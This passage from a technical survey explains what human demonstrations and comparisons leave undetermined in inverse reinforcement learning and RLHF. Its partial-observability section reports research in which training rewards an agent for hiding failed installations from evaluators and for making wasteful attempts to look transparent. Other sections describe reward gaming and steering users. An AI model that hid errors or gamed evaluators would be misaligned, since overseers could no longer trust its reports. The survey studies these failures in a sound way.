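The observer can estimate $\pi$ and $P$ by counting, but doesn't know the demonstrator's value function $v$. Cao and colleagues prove that $v$ can be any function of the state. Substituting this reward into the definition of $Q$, with $v$ as the value function, gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, which yields the observed policy $\pi$. $v$ also satisfies the equation that defines the value function, and that equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function for this reward.

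Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. The remaining $n$ unknowns are the values of $v$.

The simplest choice is $v = 0$, which makes the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$. If the courier uses A on 18% of runs, this gives A a reward of −0.34 and B a reward of −0.04. The true rewards are 0.3 and 0.6, but the difference of 0.3 is correct. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the reward with $v = 0$ gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. The guarantee generally holds only for the discount factor and transition probabilities under which the demonstrator acted.

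### When the environment changes

The arbitrary function $v$ acts as potential shaping, with $v$ in place of $-\Phi$ and the shaping term averaged over the next state. It is harmless while the environment stays the same, but a small example shows how it can mislead an agent once the environment changes.

Imagine two rooms joined by a door. In each room the agent can stay or go through the door, and nothing it does has any true reward. A demonstrator who knows this chooses at random. With a discount factor of 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the first room and 10 for the second, shaping turns the zero reward into this one:

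| Action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in the first room | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Go from the first room to the second | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Stay in the second room | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
| Go from the second room to the first | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

An agent that moves to the second room and stays there earns 9 and then −1 at every later step. The later steps have a discounted total of $-0.9/(1-0.9) = -9$, so the whole plan is worth 0. Every other plan that starts in the first room is also worth 0. A demonstrator with this reward would therefore behave exactly like one with no reward.

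Now suppose somebody locks the door, but the agent still gives itself 9 for trying to go through it. It stays in the first room and tries again at every step. The agent values this at $9/(1-0.9) = 90$, but the true value is 0. If each attempt also used electricity worth 0.1, the learned reward for going through would be 8.9, and the agent would still keep trying. It would lose a discounted total of 1, whereas it would lose nothing by staying still.

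The agent makes this mistake because its reward depends only on the room and the action, so the 9 includes the benefit of arriving in the second room. If the reward also depended on the next state and followed the shaping formula exactly, a failed attempt would earn $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$. But the demonstrator never encountered a locked door, so any reward for a failed attempt is consistent with the data.

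The difficulty remains even if every outcome occurred during the demonstrations. Suppose a door sticks and opens on 90% of attempts, and the true reward is zero whether or not it opens. A reward of 100 for getting through and −900 for failing also averages zero, so it fits the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. But if the agent works in a building where the door opens on 91% of attempts, those rewards average 10 per attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ, the learned average reward can be any number. Their result allows rewards of any size. If the designers know that every reward lies between −1 and 1, the change from 90% to 91% can shift the average by at most 0.02.

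For a noisy demonstrator of known $\lambda$, whether the ambiguity does harm depends on what the learner will do with the reward.

| Intended use | Does the ambiguity matter? |
|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the same environment | No |
| Comparing two policies there | No |
| Finding the best policy after some actions become unavailable | No |
| Finding the best policy after actions start to have different effects | Usually |
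| Finding the best policy with a different discount factor | Usually |

An assumption about one action can remove the ambiguity. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains the method that economists use. Suppose the observer knows the reward of one action $a_s$ in each state $s$. Applying the formula to that action gives

$$v(s) = r(s,a_s) - \lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_s)\, v(s') .$$

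This gives one linear equation per state, and together the equations have a single solution. Once the observer knows $v$, the formula gives the reward of every other action. The robot can do this using route B, which it knows is worth 0.6. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward of some fixed policy in each state is also enough.

Analysts sometimes set the known reward to zero for convenience. This is safe when they only want to predict behaviour in the same environment. But if the shaped reward in the two rooms were the true one, an analyst who set the reward for staying to zero would conclude that nothing mattered in either room, and so would fail to predict that the demonstrator would keep trying a locked door.

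Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. Kang examines one popular method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the agent's and trains the agent to fool it. Under ideal training, the classifier recovers only $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which the observer could get by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. Turning this into a reward requires four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the possible moves link the states closely enough, and training reaches its exact optimum. The first condition excludes the shaped reward in the two rooms, which gives different rewards for staying and going. But it is a strong assumption, because in the one-state delivery problem a reward that depends only on the state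 could not favour either route.

### Several demonstrators

The observer can watch people who share a reward function but face different circumstances, instead of assuming part of the answer. For example, a second demonstrator in the two rooms might have a discount factor of 0.5. Under the shaped reward, moving to the second room and staying there would be worth $9 - 0.5/(1-0.5) = 8$ to this person, so they would usually go through the door. Under the true reward of zero, they would still choose at random, and this behaviour rules out the shaped reward. A demonstrator who faces a locked door would also rule it out, by trying the door no more often than chance.

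For the general case, write the formula once for each demonstrator. Both versions must give the same reward, so

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi_1(a \mid s)}{\pi_2(a \mid s)} = v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s') - v_1(s) + \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s') .$$

These $nk$ linear equations, one for each state and action, have $2n$ unknowns, the values of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so one degree of freedom always remains. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is known up to a constant if the two environments differ enough to leave no other freedom.

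Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that one can check on a computer. Let $P_{i,a}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the environment of demonstrator $i$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1 .$$

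The rank is the number of independent equations. The two-room example needs a rank of 3, which it has whenever the two discount factors differ. With three demonstrators, the corresponding matrix needs a rank of $3n - 1$.

Two discount factors in a single environment are enough only if the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked in the same way, have rank $n - 1$. This means the actions must affect the next state in enough different ways.

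No number of demonstrators is enough to recover the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of everything they do. A courier who loses 5 units of reward on every rainy day behaves exactly like one who doesn't mind rain, because neither can change the weather. Rolland and colleagues point out that such variables are common in economics and finance, where customer demand and stock prices often behave this way. The ambiguity they prove is harmless while no one can control the variable, but it would matter to an agent that could move the courier's business to a drier town.

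The rank condition also assumes exact knowledge of the policies and the transition probabilities. If the two environments are nearly the same, small errors in estimating them can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

### Demonstrators who change their minds

So far, each demonstrator has used a fixed discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $1/(1+kt)$, where $k$ is a constant. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With $k = 1$, the plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. After buying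 the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so the person would rather go home.

Such a person's behaviour depends on whether they foresee the change. A *naive* agent buys the membership and never uses it. A *sophisticated* agent expects to give up and doesn't buy it. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three behave identically under exponential discounting, the only kind that never reverses a preference as time passes.

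Observing someone who knows the reward can leave it unclear what they should do under consistent discounting. Suppose a visit to the dentist has a reward of −1 today and 2 tomorrow, and the person gives tomorrow half the weight of today. The visit is then worth $-1 + 2/2 = 0$, so they go half the time. Someone who found the visit neither unpleasant nor useful would do the same. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the visit is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$ to the first person and 0 to the second.

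Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost every environment where episodes have a limited length, for any true reward there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under a discount factor $\gamma$. The only possible exception is when $\gamma$ equals the weight that the person gives to the next step, 0.5 in the dentist example. Even then, such rewards exist in some environments with longer episodes, because the person's hyperbolic weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 while exponential weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/4.

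If the demonstrator discounts exponentially, a learner can avoid the problem by planning with the same discount factor. A hyperbolic demonstrator has no single discount factor to copy, and an assistant that naively copied the hyperbolic weights would repeat the person's mistakes, such as buying gym memberships and not using them. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it does not settle whether asking the person would help.

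### When the observer doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is

All these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that connects a reward function to a policy a *planner*, which includes all of a person's skills and biases. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

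Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed policy. If the courier always takes B, all of these explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | 1 for each delivery, −0.5 for each disturbance |
| Takes the worst route | −1 for each delivery, 0.5 for each disturbance |
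| Takes B whatever the reward | Any reward, including zero |
| Takes the route with the highest immediate reward | 1 for using B, 0 for using A |

Watching the courier in more towns doesn't help, because her behaviour across all of them is just a longer policy. The same four kinds of explanation fit that policy too.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits reproduces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two explanations in the table add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the shortest possible. The second explanation reverses both the planner and the reward of the first, so the two have nearly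 the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. They argue that it has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so the policy alone can't supply these details.

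Explanations of nearly the same length can still differ greatly in probability. If simplicity determines the prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation ten bits shorter than another is about 1,000 times as probable. Such a difference could come entirely from the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single symbol. But an instruction to find the largest value is no simpler than an instruction to find the smallest, so simplicity gives no principled reason to prefer the courier's reward to its opposite.

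Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that the observer needs assumptions about people that go beyond simplicity. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with enough data, would determine the rest.

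The delivery robot could start from choices whose rewards it already knows. Suppose the courier sometimes had to choose between B and the harmless route with a success rate of 0.3, and took B on 82% of those runs. This fits a courier who prefers better routes, with $\lambda = 0.2$. If the robot assumes she chooses between A and B the same way, it can use the earlier table to find the hidden cost.

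A plausible assumption about how the courier chooses can still be wrong. Suppose the birds are undisturbed, but she takes B out of habit on half of her runs and chooses as before on the rest. She then uses A on only 37% of runs, and a robot that assumes $\lambda = 0.2$ infers a hidden cost of 0.31. It switches to B to avoid this nonexistent cost, and more data make it more confident. Checking her other choices wouldn't reveal the mistake, because with this habit she would take B over the harmless route on 91% of runs, as would a more careful courier with $\lambda = 0.13$ and no habit. A robot that estimated $\lambda$ from those choices would infer a cost of 0.27 and still use B.

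### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator may also still be learning what they like while the observer watches. A new courier, for example, might try two routes for months before settling on one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The demonstrator sees the reward for each action they take, but the observer sees only the actions.

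The first assumption is only that the demonstrator's average regret goes to zero. An observer can then learn to act well by copying the demonstrator's previous action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is at most 1 more than the demonstrator's, so its average regret goes to zero too. With several states, the observer copies the demonstrator's last action in the current state.

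The observer can't learn the full reward function under this assumption. A demonstrator who takes the first action from the start and never tries another has no regret if that action earns 1 and the others earn 0, or if all the actions earn the same. The observer's average error in at least one of these cases stays above a fixed amount, whatever it predicts and however long it watches. This is a worst-case result, and an observer who knew exactly how the demonstrator explores could do better, since many exploration methods try an action less often the worse it looks.

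The second model assumes that the demonstrator chooses noisily, with a known $\lambda$, and that their reward estimates converge to the true rewards. The observer can then use the frequency of each action so far as an estimate of the demonstrator's policy and apply the logarithm formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's total error grows at about the same rate. The observer's average error therefore goes to zero, once the observer has fixed the constant that cannot be determined from behaviour.

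Suppose the new courier uses A on half of her first 100 runs and then settles at 18%, the right share for a hidden cost of 0.5. After 1,000 runs, her overall share is 21%, and the robot estimates a cost of 0.46. After 10,000 runs, the estimate is 0.496. Her early mistakes affect the estimate less as the runs accumulate, but because of them the robot needs more runs to get close to 0.5.

The bound weakens as the least common action becomes rarer, because a small error in a small probability causes a large error in its logarithm. It also requires a demonstrator who eventually estimates every reward correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this is unrealistic for people with limited abilities and leave better models of such people to future work.

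## What do human comparisons leave undetermined?

People can often judge a result they couldn't produce themselves. Many people who couldn't write a clear proof of a hard theorem could still say which of two proofs they found easier to follow. Developers of language models therefore collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train the models on those choices, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

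### From comparisons to a trained model

A person sees a prompt $x$ and two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and picks one. Developers usually assume that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If the two answers have equal rewards, the person picks each half the time. If the reward for $y_1$ is higher by 1, they pick $y_1$ 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they pick it 88% of the time. This is the earlier rule for noisy demonstrators, applied to two options with $\lambda = 1$, so it treats the person's degree of rationality as known.

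The developers then fit a *reward model* $\hat r$, usually a neural network that gives each answer a score, so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In the last step they train the language model itself, which is the policy $\pi$. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

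Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises moving away from it. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in reward. Scores of 3 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 101, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. This is harmless within a prompt, because adding 100 to every score multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled into probabilities. The constants matter if developers compare scores across prompts, for example to find the questions their model answers worst. They also matter in a long conversation, where a model trained on the sum of its scores could raise its total by steering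 the user towards prompts with high constants.

The delivery robot could use comparisons to learn whether route A disturbs the birds. Suppose the courier knows the answer and compares successful deliveries on routes A and B. She picks the delivery on B half the time if the birds are undisturbed, and 62% of the time if A has a hidden cost of 0.5. If the birds are undisturbed, each comparison gives the robot about 0.03 nats of evidence, so about 100 comparisons take it from even odds to 20 to 1 that they are undisturbed. With the cheap microphone, it needed about 15,000 runs.

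### Answers that nobody compared

If people compare answer 1 with answer 2, and answer 3 with answer 4, but never compare across the pairs, a reward model can add 100 to the scores of answers 3 and 4 and fit the data equally well. Reward models fill such gaps by assuming that similar answers have similar rewards, and whether this is sound depends on which similarities the model uses.

If a reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and the two answers in every comparison are equally long, the data determine the weight on accuracy but are consistent with any weight on length. A weight of 0.01 per word would give an answer with 500 extra words a bonus of 5, which means the model would predict that people prefer it to an equally accurate shorter answer 99% of the time. Training the policy on these scores would make its answers longer. The Kullback–Leibler penalty would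 limit how much longer, but correcting the weight would require new comparisons between short and long answers.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Skalse and colleagues proved that if evaluators see complete sequences of states and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, their comparisons determine the return of every sequence up to a single constant. The reward functions that fit those comparisons differ only by potential shaping, so the comparisons are enough to determine the best policy.

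A person who asks an AI agent to install software may see only a log file. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses evaluators who observe part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and compare the returns they expect. Ordinary RLHF treats their choices as if they had seen everything, so it learns how good each sequence looks to them and trains the policy to maximise that.

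In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success earns 10 and failure earns −5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, and its reward is −6 because the user dislikes hidden errors. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped after the driver or hid a failure. The table shows the average return of each choice in two versions of the example. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

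| After installing the driver | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (suspicion 50%) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first version, the agent should install CUDA openly, but RLHF trains it to hide errors. An open failure has a return of −4. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. It therefore expects a return of −2, so a hidden failure looks better than an open one. To remove this incentive, the evaluator would have to believe that a silent log has more than an 83% chance of hiding a failure.

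In the second version, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping produces a silent log, and this evaluator is so suspicious of silent logs that it rates an open attempt higher, even one that will probably fail. The agent therefore makes the attempt to show that it isn't hiding anything, which lowers its true return by 3.5.

Lang and colleagues call the first kind of behaviour *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better than the truly best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate the return by more. They call the second *overjustification*, in which the policy reduces the evaluator's underestimates at the expense of true return. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that RLHF prefers to the truly best one must show at least one of the two. The reason is simple bookkeeping:

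$$\text{apparent return} = \text{true return} + \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}.$$

RLHF's policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. So its average overestimate must be higher than the best policy's, or its average underestimate must be lower. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

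Developers who knew exactly what evaluators believe after each observation could build those beliefs into the learning method. The comparisons would then determine the return function except for a constant and any change that meets two conditions. The change must average to zero under the evaluator's belief after every possible observation, and it must come from some change to the rewards of individual states. If $\mathbf B$ turns returns into the returns the evaluator expects, and $\Gamma$ turns state rewards into returns, the remaining ambiguity is

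$$\ker \mathbf B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma .$$

Even then, the CUDA example remains dangerously ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. If the evaluator considers the cases equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the data, but so does a reward of 0 for success with messages left on and 20 for success with them switched off, which would lead the agent to hide errors.

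In another of the paper's examples, the ambiguity disappears. After installing Python, the agent may install the NumPy package, and by default a successful installation adds nothing to the log. If the log shows nothing about NumPy, the agent may have installed it or stopped after Python. But the evaluator can recognise three other sequences, and the return for stopping after Python can be calculated from theirs. It equals the return for installing Python and then failing with NumPy, minus the return for only failing with NumPy, plus the return for doing nothing. Once the learner knows this number and the evaluator's belief about which of the two happened, it can work out the return for installing both packages when the log doesn't show NumPy.

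Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated evaluators. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four cases, while a learner given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that some ambiguity remains in that case. They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned return. Finding out what people believe about everything they didn't see is a harder problem, particularly because these beliefs vary from person to person.

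Sometimes the evaluator knows more than the learner about what happened. Suppose the courier compares runs knowing which ones disturbed the birds, while the robot has to guess from recordings. On runs that did disturb them, the robot's model assigns disturbance a probability of only 50%. If the true penalty is 0.5, the robot has to infer a penalty of 1 to explain the courier's comparisons, and more comparisons only make it more confident in that wrong value.

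*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) derives a general bound for this situation. The learner estimates hidden states with an imperfect model of the environment, and the error in its reward estimate has three parts. The first is sampling error, which falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ comparisons. The other two come from wrong estimates of the hidden states and from a term that keeps the calculation stable. Together they are of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the state estimates. So after a number of comparisons of order $1/\varepsilon$, the bound improves little unless the model of the environment improves too. An upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error stops falling, but the courier's example shows that it can. The analysis also requires the influence of past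 states to fade quickly enough to stop errors from building up.

### People who differ in ways the data omit

Suppose a city asks residents to compare a new delivery route with the present one, and 60% of them would gain 1 from the new route while 40% would lose 3. Most residents prefer the new route, but their average change is −0.6. A reward model trained on their answers, without knowing who gave each one, scores the new route $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$ above the present one.

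*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a person's identity, their mood, or the instructions they were following. The paper proves that if the data contain every pair of alternatives equally often, the learned reward ranks the alternatives by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each alternative by the average share of comparisons it wins. Adding a slow detour to the city's survey shows how this works.

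| Route | Worth to 60% of residents | Worth to 40% | Mean | Borda count, first two routes only | Borda count, all three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Detour | −1 | −1 | −1 | – | 0.2 |

Including the detour, which nobody wants, moves the present route from second place to first, because everyone prefers the present route to the detour but only 60% prefer the new route to the detour. The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who like the new route claimed to prefer the detour to the present route, the present route's count would fall to 0.4 and the new route would win.

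With three routes, the learned order happens to match the order of the means. But if the 60% gained 5 from the new route instead of 1, its mean would be 1.8, the highest of the three. Every resident would still make the same choices, so the reward model would still rank the present route first. No analysis of the comparisons could detect the difference, because the two populations produce identical data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from such comparisons, there is a population whose average preferences it ranks wrongly.

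If each resident chose noisily according to the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons would provide a little information about the strength of people's preferences. The new route would win only 46% of comparisons with the present one, because residents who lose 3 would almost never choose it, while those who gain 1 would sometimes choose the present route by mistake. But many other mixtures of residents would also produce 46%.

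Except with some unusual distributions, comparisons recover the order of the means if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative. Ordinary random error can meet this condition, but the city's survey doesn't because residents disagree strongly about the new route and not at all about the present one.

The mean isn't always the right target either. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help students from poor families pay for college. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on users' choices leads it to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them. Ranking by the mean would fix this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues say it could be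 dangerous because it would also give the most power to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

Researchers have proposed that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, with no labels showing the model which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the bottom of each answer's estimated range as its score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

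Comparisons don't fully determine these ranges. A common version, the Gaussian reward model, gives each answer a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. Its choice probabilities are

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves these probabilities unchanged. Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 therefore predict the same choices as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Neither change affects which answer has the higher bottom of its range. But the scale does affect how strongly the scores pull against the Kullback–Leibler penalty in training, and no one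 can tell from these numbers alone whether an answer is good or merely better than a bad one.

Their remedy is to add two labels to individual answers, such as "at least acceptable" and "excellent". Each label records whether the answer's worth exceeds a fixed threshold, $\tau_1$ or $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values at which $\Phi$ equals the shares of positive labels, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1 .$$

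With thresholds of 0 and 1, an answer rated at least acceptable in 84% of labels and excellent in 50% has $z_1 \approx 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. The same calculation determines the mean and standard deviation of every kind of answer in the labelled data.

The method still assumes a normal distribution. 60% of residents rate the new route above 0, so any normal distribution that fits this has a positive mean, but the true mean is −0.6. The method also depends on the source of its labels. Most datasets don't include such labels, so Fang and colleagues took them from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. This improved results on four datasets in which people disagree, but the scale of the new scores depends on how those models score quality.

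### Judgements about what comes next

People often judge an unfinished piece of work by how they expect it to turn out. A chess player who prefers a position with an extra queen probably wants the queen because it helps them win, not for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a reward model doesn't account for this.

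Marklund and his co-authors assume that a person comparing two short sequences of states judges each by the sum of its rewards plus $V(s_T)$, the value the person expects to follow from the final state $s_T$. The standard method counts only the rewards within the sequence. When the person compares two single steps from the same state, one leading to $s$ and the other to $s'$, the choice depends on $V(s) - V(s')$, but the standard method treats it as the result of a difference in reward between $s$ and $s'$. They prove that if these comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

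The three-state example fits a courier robot. While the robot waits, an order arrives with a probability of 1 in 15 per step. It then loads the parcel for a reward of −1 and delivers it for a reward of 20, after which it has to wait again. It can also stay at the loading bay indefinitely, with a reward of −1 per step.

| State | True reward | Value compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
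| Loading | −1 | 16.8 |
| Delivering | 20 | 18.9 |

Loading has a high value because a delivery is about to follow. The best policy delivers every parcel and earns about 1.1 per step. But a robot that treats the values as rewards gets 16.8 per step if it loads forever and only about 2.1 if it makes deliveries. So it never leaves the loading bay, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Potential shaping also adds values to the reward, but it subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves, so the robot couldn't collect the same value repeatedly.

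A small mistake can have the same effect. If orders arrived on only 1% of steps, a learned reward that was correct except for giving loading 1 instead of −1 would make the robot stay there. The 2025 paper proves that even if only a tiny amount of value is mixed into the reward, the result is disastrous in some version of this environment. Environments are vulnerable if the agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can easily remain in states that are valuable only as steps towards them. In the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. The proof covers only the three-state example, so it is unclear how many real tasks are this sensitive.

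Learners can avoid the mistake by estimating $r$ and $V$ separately, using a model of choice that includes both. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove that the recovered reward function expresses the person's long-run preferences, even if the person is wrong about how the environment works. The result requires that some reward function expresses those preferences, that the person prefers one sequence to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that the starting point of this imagined future has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. The method also works for people who ignore the future, because it can set $V$ to zero.

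The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Comparing sequences that end in the same state helps, because the expected future then cancels. The person might compare "load, load, deliver" with "wait, load, deliver". These differ only in the first step, so the person picks the first sequence 27% of the time, which correctly shows that loading is worth 1 less than waiting. In the grid experiment, such comparisons sped up learning, especially when the expected future strongly influenced people's choices.

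### Inferring the reward from a trained language model

Someone who has only the finished model might want to know what its training rewarded. If training reached its exact optimum, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

An investigator who knew $\beta$ and both probabilities could then recover the difference in reward between any two answers to the same prompt. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and investigators often work from samples of the model's answers.

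Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, pair answers from a model before and after RLHF and treat each later answer as the preferred one. They then look for a weighted sum of the answers' features that scores the preferred answers higher. Many sets of weights do this, so their method concentrates on the pairs that the current weights rank incorrectly or score almost equally, and requires the preferred answer to score higher by a fixed margin. They prove that this makes the set of acceptable weights strictly smaller.

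The theorem's margin rules out different rankings only if something else limits the size of the weights, as penalties in training often do. Without such a limit, any weights that put every preferred answer ahead, even by a tiny amount, can be multiplied by a large enough number to satisfy any margin, and the new weights rank all answers as before. The margin can also rule out the true rewards if two answers have nearly equal rewards.

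The experiments are better evidence. Patel and colleagues trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward, so they could compare the reward they recovered with the true one. Their method came closer than earlier methods. When they trained new models on the recovered reward, toxicity fell nearly as far as with the original. But this check is possible only when the true reward is known. Even a perfect reconstruction recovers the reward model used in training, including any errors in how it represented what people wanted.

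### When acceptable answers can be learned

A learner may not need the whole reward function if it only has to find an acceptable answer. Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that sees prompts with several answers each, all drawn from a fixed language model and each labelled acceptable or not. Given a new prompt and new answers from the same model, it has to pick an acceptable one. If at least 10% of the model's answers to each prompt are acceptable, 47 answers are enough to include an acceptable one with 99% probability, but the learner still has to recognise it.

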